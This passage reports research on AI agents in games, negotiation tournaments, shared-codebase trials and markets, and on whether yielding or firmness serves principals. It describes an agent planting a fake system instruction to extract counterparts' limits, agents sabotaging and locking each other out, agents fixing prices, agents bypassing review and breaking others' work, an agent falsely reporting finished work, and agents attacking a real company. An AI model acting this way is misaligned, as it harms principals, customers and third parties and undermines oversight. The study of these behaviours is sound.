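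The most consistent predictor was a game about team production. Ten players in two groups of five draw tokens from a shared pool of 200 to improve their own part of a product. A group's output depends on its members' parts multiplied together and on how much of the pool remains. If both groups produce enough, each player earns 20 points minus the tokens it drew, so the best choice is to draw just enough for both groups to succeed. When everyone draws six tokens, both groups succeed and each player earns 14. When everyone draws ten, they also succeed but earn only 10. When everyone draws five, the product fails and each player loses 5.

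Models that drew more tokens in this game wrote reports that scored lower on all three measures. After the researchers adjusted for model size and scores on several capability tests, drawing one standard deviation more tokens was associated with a drop of 0.02 in accuracy, 0.16 in quality and 0.23 in completeness. Because they used the average number of tokens drawn, the result does not show whether drawing too few would also predict worse reports.

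The other games gave mixed results. In a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, models that made more effort wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Models that gave more to their group in a public goods game wrote reports that were less accurate and less complete, though of higher quality. Heavy use of a common pool was associated with much higher quality when players could not fine each other, and much lower quality when they could. Models' behaviour in these two pool games is probably correlated, which can produce large, opposite estimates that mean little separately. More cooperative models, meaning those that gave more or took less, did not reliably make better teams.

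A set of games takes about a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for one scientific project, so the games could still help researchers choose which models to test further. But the researchers describe the links as associations, because models that differ in their play also differ in many other ways. A prompting experiment in the same study comes closer to a causal test. Agents asked to reason about what the others were thinking played closer to the best result for the group, but in the scientific teams the same kind of prompt raised completeness by only 0.02 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

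## Tournaments: yielding, firmness and friendliness in negotiation

In most of the laboratory games, copies of one model play each other. But an agent that negotiates for a principal will often face agents that other people designed, some of whom will have aimed only to win. Researchers can study this situation with tournaments, in which each entrant submits an agent and the organisers pair it with all the others.

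### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In each round, two programs get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0.

The table shows what the program in each row scores over ten rounds against the program in each column. (Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, then copies its partner.)

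| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Against a program that always defects, tit-for-tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine. A program that always cooperates gets nothing in all ten rounds, while the defector collects 50 points.

An agent that cooperates unconditionally can also make exploitation the most successful strategy in its group. If each program plays all three, including a copy of itself, always-defect comes first with 74 points, ahead of tit-for-tat with 69 and always-cooperate with 60. Without always-cooperate, tit-for-tat scores 39 and always-defect 24.

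Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It never scores more than its partner in a match, but it did well with a wide range of partners. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, and the top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice. Niceness alone was not enough, however, and how lenient an agent can safely be depends on the other entrants. A more lenient program that defects only after its partner defects twice in a row would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second, where some entrants had written programs to find partners they could exploit.

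### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs always carried out their own moves and saw their partner's moves without error, but agents at work make mistakes. If the testing agent's job crashes and occupies the shared machine past the end of its slot, the reporting agent may mistake this for greed.

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and one defects by accident. Its partner retaliates in the next round, the first agent retaliates for that, and so on. Each agent then alternates between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A second accident can leave both defecting, earning 1 point each per round.

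A common remedy is to forgive some defections. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a generous version of tit-for-tat in 1992, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. The payoffs determine how often it can safely do so. A partner that defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points immediately, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the agent retaliates, the partner loses 3 points in the next round, because it gets 0 instead of 3. If the agent forgives with probability *q*, then

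expected loss from defecting once = 3 × (1 − *q*)

This is at least as large as the gain of 2 if *q* is at most one third. Two agents that each forgive a third of defections end an accidental feud after two retaliations on average, and neither can gain by defecting on purpose.

Forgiveness still leaves an agent open to exploitation. Over ten rounds against a program that always defects, the generous agent scores an average of 6 points instead of tit-for-tat's 9, and the defector averages 26 instead of 14. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of evolving populations, generous strategies took over only after strict tit-for-tat had driven out most of the defectors.

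An agent that knows it defected by accident can also restore cooperation by accepting one retaliation without answering it. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found in 1995 that this strategy, called contrition, coped well with accidental defections, as did generosity. Contrition gives an exploiter nothing extra, but it doesn't help if the partner has misread a cooperative move as a defection.

### Yielding is not the same as finding joint gains

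The prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, but negotiators can usually choose among many agreements. The most accommodating offer may be a poor one for the pair. Suppose agents A and B have to divide a machine's time and storage. All of the time is worth 8 points to A, and all of the storage is worth 2. For B, the values are reversed.

| Agreement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both equally | 5 | 5 | 10 |
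| A yields everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A takes the time, B takes the storage | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A takes the storage, B takes the time | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If A yields everything, the total is no higher than if the agents split both resources, because yielding only moves points from A to B. The other 6 points come from logrolling, a trade in which each agent gives up what it values less. An agent with an altruism weight of 1 would prefer this trade if it knew both sides' values, but would be indifferent between an equal split and giving everything away.

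In practice, the agents have to discover each other's values, and a quick concession can prevent this. If B proposes to split both resources equally and A agrees to be pleasant, the talks end before either has mentioned its priorities. If each instead holds out for at least 7 points, an equal split gives neither enough. Both can reach 7 only if A's share of the time exceeds its share of the storage by at least two thirds. To find such an agreement, the agents have to ask what the other needs.

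The psychologists Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin developed this idea into dual-concern theory in *Social Conflict* (1986). They treat negotiators' concern for their own results as separate from their concern for the other side's. Negotiators who care only about the other side's results yield, and those who care only about their own try to force the other side to yield. Those who care about both look for a solution that serves both sides.

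Carsten De Dreu, Laurie Weingart and Seungwoo Kwon tested the theory in 2000 by combining the results of 28 studies of human negotiators. People who cared about the other side achieved higher joint results than selfish people, but not when their resistance to yielding was low. Experimenters can raise this resistance by giving negotiators an ambitious target or a high minimum. Two considerate people without such a target tend to settle for an obvious compromise. These studies are about people, but they suggest that telling an AI agent to "care about the other side" would work better if it also had a firm target.

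### Warmth in the MIT competition

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a much larger tournament modelled on Axelrod's. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations. The study appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini. The organisers told it to behave as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take its approach only from the entrant's instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. The contracts covered several issues, so the agents could gain by trading concessions. An agent that reached no deal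 earned nothing in the price negotiations and 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the contract negotiations.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One researcher independently scored a fifth of the instructions, and those scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's. The scores measure how warm and dominant the entrants told their agents to be, and the agents may not have behaved that way.

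The table compares agents with the same dominance score. It shows how much more or less an agent earned on average if its instructions scored 50 points higher for warmth.

| Negotiation | Ended in a deal | Warmer agent, all negotiations | Warmer agent, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1 (could be chance) |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
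| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although their terms were usually slightly worse. In the rental negotiation, agents earned about 2,700 points per deal, roughly 2,200 more than from an impasse. An agent that makes ten more deals in every hundred negotiations therefore gains about 220 points per negotiation, which more than makes up for losing 90 points on each deal.

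This advantage depends on how bad an impasse is for the principal. If the principal had another offer worth 2,500 points and the agents bargained in the same way, the ten extra deals would add only about 22 points per negotiation, while the worse terms would subtract about 65. A warm agent of this kind is therefore better suited to a principal who badly needs a deal than to one who can easily go elsewhere.

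Warm agents also created more value, meaning the two sides together earned more, but this was again because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no clear relationship with the total. The total varied by only about 2 percent among employment deals and 5 percent among rental deals, so there was little variation for warmth to explain. The competition therefore provides little evidence that warm agents are better at finding trades like the one between machine time and storage.

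The same is true of the impression that agents left. After each negotiation, the agents rated how satisfied they were with the outcome, the process and the relationship. Warm agents got higher ratings, but among completed deals, even the difference between a warmth score of 0 and one of 100 corresponded to at most 0.04 points on ratings of about 5.7. What satisfied the counterparts was apparently having a deal. (In a separate check, ratings that an AI agent gave on a person's behalf correlated moderately well with that person's own ratings.)

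Dominant agents claimed about $3 more in the chair negotiation for each additional 50 points of dominance. They also got slightly better terms when they agreed on an employment contract. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, dominance had no statistically significant relationship with the deal rate in any of the four negotiations, although they write that it increases the risk of an impasse. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations ended in an impasse more often.

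### A ruthless agent and a therapist

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a tournament entry called "The Art of the Deal". Its author told the agent to use ruthless tactics and said that "fairness or perception does not matter". Other agents routinely walked away, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value for itself.

"Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, with the words "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." It also had to use everything it learned from listening to get as much value as possible out of the deal. It reached many deals, earned well, created value and left its counterparts satisfied. It was friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, but its author did not want it to give anything away.

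Vaccaro and colleagues compare the success of warm agents with that of Axelrod's nice programs, but the parallel is loose. Axelrod called a program nice if it never defected first, and tit-for-tat, one such program, sends no friendly messages. Tit-for-tat also depends on meeting the same partner again, whereas the agents at MIT treated every negotiation as a single encounter and could punish an exploiter only by refusing the deal in front of them.

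The results are also correlations, because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents. People who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. Warm agents asked more questions, for example, and questions could lead to deals whatever the tone. A stronger test would randomly assign different levels of warmth to otherwise identical agents. Warmth and dominance together also explained no more than about 1 percent of the variation in what agents earned, so an agent's friendliness is a poor predictor of how any single negotiation will go. The entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the preliminary round, because they made their agents colder and more dominant on average after seeing the results.

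Openness with a counterpart carries a particular risk for language models. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and assured them that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. The agent was among the best at claiming value but ranked near the bottom for counterpart satisfaction. To trade machine time for storage, A has to reveal which of the two it values more. It doesn't have to reveal the least it would accept, and it can lose most of its gain if it does.

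### Firm bargaining over a price

In December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five AI models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) very probably describes the same tournament, since the numbers match and most of the researchers work at Yale.

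In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one product for up to ten rounds. Each had a private limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. For 400 of these, some price was within both limits. All the agents had the same instructions, which included advice to open ambitiously and make gradually smaller concessions.

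The researchers measured how the two sides divided the available gain. If the buyer can pay up to $100 and the seller can accept as little as $60, the gain is $40, and a price of $70 gives the buyer three quarters of it. For four of the five models, the table shows each side's average share of the gain and how often it reached a deal when one was possible.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
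|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 bargained hard and got the largest share and the most deals in both roles, though one might expect a hard bargainer to make fewer deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals. In each round it gave up an average of 67 percent of the remaining gap between its offer and its limit, compared with 47 percent for o3.

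Bergemann and colleagues attribute the small share to quick concessions, because a buyer that soon raises its offer shows the seller how much it is willing to pay. Quick concessions do not explain why Flash reached fewer deals, since they should make agreement easier. The researchers link the missing deals to a tendency to walk away, and Flash's negotiations as a buyer were also the shortest. It may have lost deals by giving up too early rather than by conceding too much.

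Quick concessions were not always a weakness either. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, but it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Suppose the limit is $50. A seller that opens at $152 and gives up 55 percent of the distance to its limit is still asking for about $96. A seller that opens at $100 and gives up 43 percent is asking for about $79. The first seller has conceded far more but is still in the stronger position, so adding up concessions can be a poor measure of how much an agent has given away.

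The comparison covers only five models, and they differ in much more than how readily they yield. For example, o3 is a reasoning model, so it may have planned better. The results therefore show a correlation between bargaining style and success, like the MIT results.

Firm bargaining also caused some harm. For the other 200 products, no price could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have walked away. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5 percent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. The seller's principal would have lost money on each of those sales.

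The studies from MIT and Yale measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a softer agent reaches more deals. The MIT researchers scored the friendliness of an agent's instructions, while Bergemann and colleagues recorded how fast its offers moved. An agent can be warm and still open with a high demand. Impasses were also much more common at MIT, where between a quarter and over a third of negotiations failed. An agent gains more from avoiding impasses when they are frequent, and the terms matter more when nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, as in the Yale tournament.

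### Joint gains and reputation

In a price negotiation, one side's gain is the other's loss. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested language models on cases from a business-school negotiation course, some of which allow trades between issues. They collected more than 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 sessions involving business students.

In one case, two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with several terms. The researchers compared the total value they created with that created by 23 pairs of students, on a normalised scale. The models negotiated first without help, then with added software that made them track what each side wanted and plan their goals for each round.

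| Negotiators | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Grok-3 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Students | 0.87 | – |

The help improved the weaker negotiators most and made little difference to GPT-5. The models created more value when they had to work out the other side's priorities, even though nobody told them to concede more. This is what we would expect from the example of machine time and storage. But the software also made them plan, which may explain some of the improvement.

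Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate with GPT-5. When they haggled over the price of a property, the students took about 40 percent of the gain on average. In a job negotiation with seven issues, after special coaching, they took about 54 percent, though that lead could be due to chance.

In the tournament between models, those with better reputations took smaller shares. Average reputation scores ranged from about 0.55 to 0.65, and a score higher by that much corresponded to a share about 2 percentage points smaller. This may be either because an agent that cares about its reputation holds back, or because counterparts think well of an agent that gave them a good deal. Still, GPT-5 was among the best negotiators and also had one of the best reputations, so the trade-off isn't strict. Models that lied more than their counterparts also took slightly larger shares, so a principal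 who rewards an agent only for its share may encourage it to lie.

### Offers of more than half

The clearest cases of excessive generosity come from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this would offer almost nothing. People usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often reject much lower offers.

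Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to make proposals for sums between $10 and $10,000. They varied whether the model was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether the responder was a person or another AI. The average offers were:

| Model | Share offered to the other player |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% |
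| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% |

An offer of more than half is hard to justify as strategy, because an equal split is already very likely to be accepted. With $1,000 to divide, a proposer that offers 68 percent keeps $320 when it could probably have kept $500. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may have made some of them too generous. A very low offer can also be costly. A proposer that offers 8 percent keeps $920 if the responder accepts, but this beats an equal split only if responders accept more than about 54 percent of the time. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that all six models gave up a considerable part of what they could have earned.

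The averages don't show how much a model's offers can depend on whom it is playing for, which matters for agents with principals. When Llama 3.3 70B divided $10 with another AI, it offered about 92 percent if it was playing for itself, but advised a person to offer only about 20 percent. A model playing for itself has no use for the money and no client to let down, so its generosity is weak evidence of how it would represent somebody. The much smaller Llama 3.2 was less reassuring, advising people to offer nearly 80 percent in the same situation.

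Models can also err by being rigid. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four models with human negotiators and finds that the models tended to take extreme positions within the range of possible agreements, whatever their bargaining power, while people adapted more smoothly to the situation. In Qian and colleagues' chip game, by contrast, the language models were the most accommodating players. Language models are not generous or tough in general, so a principal would have to test the particular model in the role it will play.

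### Who pays when an agent gives too much

When an agent concedes more than it needs to, its principal loses out. In a price negotiation, the counterpart's principal gains the same amount, so only a company that owns both sides breaks even. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 percent more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. In one case, an agent paid $900 for a phone when the buyer wanted to spend $500.

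When several issues are at stake, yielding can hurt both sides. If A accepts an equal split of machine time and storage to avoid an argument, each principal ends up with 5 points instead of 8. An agent that gives in to every demand may also harm people outside the negotiation because, like the unconditional cooperator among Axelrod's programs, it rewards exploiters, who then go on to deal with other agents.

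Developers can cause the problem by rewarding the wrong thing. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models to negotiate, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but reduced their deal rate. Reinforcement learning brought the deal rate back up, but the models kept less of the gain. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. A company that judges its agents by how many deals they close, or by how pleased their counterparts are, could unintentionally produce the same effect.

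A firm limit only partly protects the principal. In the Yale tournament, agents broke their limits in fewer than 1 percent of negotiations in which a deal was possible. But suppose the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $60. If each agent got its average share of the gain, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay about $90 and o3 about $81. Both prices are within the limit, so a principal who sees only that the purchase came in under $100 can't tell that a firmer agent would have saved another $9. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents in a marketplace with real goods did not notice their losses either.

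## Trials and field observations: agents at work in shared systems

Agents at work change files, prices and traffic that other people depend on, whereas a tournament negotiation changes nothing outside the game. In trials, researchers have staged such work by giving agents real software tools and creating a conflict between them. Researchers can repeat a staged conflict many times, but they also choose what the agents disagree about. Field observations come from agents in ordinary use, such as driverless taxis on public roads, where nobody arranged the conflict or can repeat it.

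### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic modelled one trial on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. It assigned three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared server program, each in a different new programming language, and didn't tell any copy about the other two. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and became more aggressive over time. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

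| Ending | What happened | Whose instructions prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out | Those of the winner's user |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | Those of the remaining agent's user |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to stop | Depended on the terms |
| Not settled | The conflict continued until time ran out | Nobody's, reliably |

Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98 percent of the time. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

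In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner. Concern for the group can also become a reason to use force. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that shutting the others out might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

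Giving way was the most accommodating outcome, but it rewarded whichever agent refused to stop. The agents that reached a truce responded more usefully. They worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, and told them so.

### What the truces gave up

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. This fits the developers' rules about principals, because it leaves the choice of language to the people who gave the instructions.

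In several runs, however, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had suggested an objective test because it expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to seem to pick measurements that favored it. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, handed over the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

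A performance test may have little to do with what the agents' users wanted. A company might choose TypeScript because its staff already know it, and accept a slower program. The choice of test largely decided the winner, much as the choice of welfare function can decide who gets more of a shared machine. The losing agents conceded everything in dispute, and their users had no say.

The 98 percent figure therefore measures how well the agents avoided conflict with each other, and they sometimes did so in ways that hurt their principals. The agents were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to agree on a procedure. Agents from different developers might not accept each other's tests.

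### A flooded queue and a price floor

In another of Anthropic's trials, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic attributes failures of this kind to the agents' similarity. Copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so a tactic that might work for one agent overwhelms the system when all of them use it. As in the common-pool games, the agents took too much, but one agent could have done little by slowing down, because the others would still have flooded the queue. A rule limiting every agent's requests would have helped more. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on such rules, though it adds that success would depend on the agents'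 instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

Agents can also cooperate too well. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each bought the same goods at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes prices down towards cost. Agents given a private channel began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

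Whether this counts as cooperative depends on who belongs to the group. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 30 customers equally, so each earns 50. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets all the customers and earns 120, which is 70 more than before, but the sellers' total falls from 150 to 120. By the threshold formula from the theory of altruism, a weight of 70/(70 + 30), or 0.7, on the sellers' total is enough to stop a seller from cutting its price, and this protects the cartel. The price cut also saves the customers 30 in total. If the group includes them, its total doesn't change, so any seller with a weight below 1 on that total cuts its price, and a seller with a weight of 1 has no reason to protect the cartel.

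Because the game lasted many rounds, keeping prices high raised each seller's own profit, so Anthropic's agents didn't need to care about each other to do it. Their principals might have been pleased, but price-fixing is illegal in many countries and the customers paid the higher prices.

### Pairs of coding agents

The agents in the codebase trial had incompatible instructions, whereas *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents whose tasks were compatible. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, and the researchers had checked that both features could work together. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged their changes and tested both features. The benchmark included 652 tasks from 12 software libraries.

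Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features itself. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which made their edits less likely to conflict. Pairs that discussed their plans in the first message had conflicting edits in 29.4 percent of cases, compared with 51.5 percent for other pairs. But messages did not significantly improve the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their features would use.

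Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had explained its work and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32 percent, an agent failed to keep a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26 percent were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions. Most of these problems would have remained even if the agents had yielded more readily. Successful pairs committed to specifics, such as exact line ranges, and confirmed them with each other.

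Part of the gap between pairs and single agents probably comes from missing information, since a single agent could read both feature descriptions, while each agent in a pair could read only its own. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) isolates this problem. When one agent's change affected another's work and nothing in the second agent's context mentioned it, every model tested failed every time. When given a plan that included the change, the frontier models adapted every time and a small model did so 60 percent of the time.

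Newer systems have also overtaken the 25 percent figure. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, let agents turn repeated problems into rules for the team, which software then enforces. One rule required an agent that changed an interface, the part of a program that other parts rely on, to show current test results before its change could go ahead. Pairs using the system succeeded in 79.1 percent of the CooperBench tasks, after the researchers excluded 183 that they judged to be broken. On 47 tasks where every agent used Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

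| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 26 |
| Ordinary pair | 13 |
| Pair with enforced rules | 28 |

The two-task lead over the single agent could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over ordinary pairs is large. In a separate test, new agents passed 25.4 percent of behavioural checks without inherited rules, 34.6 percent when they could read the rules and 41.2 percent when software also enforced them. The rules helped partly by making the team less permissive, because a partner's change could not go through until it met the agreed conditions.

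Agents can also avoid conflict by staying apart. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together and counted how many of their proposed changes were merged into the shared code. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also doing substantial work on shared files. All the games were bad, even those made by groups that coordinated more smoothly.

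### Favours that bypass review

An agent that helps a colleague can break a rule that protects somebody else. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied pairs of agents with separate tasks in shared code. One agent needed a change to a file the other owned. The agents were told to send such requests to a reviewer, who would reject any change that harmed other teams. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer became unavailable for the next ten.

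The owner could still edit its own file, and often did so for the other agent, though nobody had told it to and it earned nothing by helping. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. Across four models, at least one favour occurred in 58.8 percent of runs. The figure was 95 percent in a version of the same test that used real software adapted from CooperBench.

Some tasks contained traps. In each, the obvious change would break an absent team's work, but a safe alternative existed. The table shows results from runs with no traps in the warm-up tasks.

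| Model | Tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43% | 75% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29% | 0% |

Claude's result shows that an agent can do favours without harming third parties, though even its harmless favours bypassed the review. The other three models did less harm when the warm-up tasks had included traps, but 25 to 52 percent of their favours on trap tasks still broke something.

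The researchers then tried different instructions with the GPT model. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped them from asking each other directly, but owners saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. Favours fell from 86 to 61 percent of tasks, and those that remained were as likely to do harm as before. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours. It also left the requesting agents' tasks unfinished, including those where help would have been safe.

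Other measures reduced the harm without stopping agents from helping. One deducted points for harmful favours. Another used an automatic check that alerted agents when something had broken and either listed the recently edited files or identified the change responsible. These tests used only trap tasks, so the last column is the product of the other two.

| Measure | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks |
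|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
| List of edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Responsible change identified | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

The penalty and the more precise feedback prevented about the same amount of harm, but agents that received feedback completed more of the requested work. Neither measure restored the review that the agents had bypassed. A company that needs every change reviewed would have to use the stricter rule and accept the delay.

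Helpers also gave up little by doing favours. Owners normally had 15 turns for each task and nearly always finished their own work. With only four turns, they stopped doing favours and still completed 98 percent of their own tasks. When the researchers told them to help if possible, favours returned to 87 percent of tasks, even with four turns. Whether the model did favours therefore depended on how many turns it had and on its instructions.

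### Deferring to the group

Agents can be too accommodating towards a group's opinion as well as its requests. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while other facts, each known to only one agent, pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 percent. An agent had to disagree with the group to help it, and the others had to take a lone objection seriously.

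Deference can also spread misconduct. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses an incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated without permission and attacked a real company. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents played an important part in this deference. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

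Training agents to resist exploitation has risks too, because it may make them treat other agents worse. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic linked this behaviour to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8.

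### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use, because the agents traded things that people owned and wanted. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100. In a short interview, they told Claude what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then made 186 deals without consulting the employees, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

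Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

The employees' instructions about bargaining style made no clear difference. Some asked for hard bargaining, while one wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, not a haggler. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the remaining difference could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell.

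Bargaining style may still matter. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and 69 people are probably too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the MIT competition. The traders were also colleagues spending money they had just been given, which may have softened the bargaining on all sides.

The employee who wanted to seem nice had himself chosen to put goodwill ahead of price, so a generous agent would have been following his wishes. An agent can also serve its principal badly in ways that have nothing to do with how firm or friendly it is. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

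### Robotaxis that give way

The longest public record of accommodating agents at work comes from driverless taxis. For years, those run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, were known for their caution. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that when a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign at the same time, the Waymo would let the other car go first. One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after a car got stuck behind a double-parked vehicle for several minutes.

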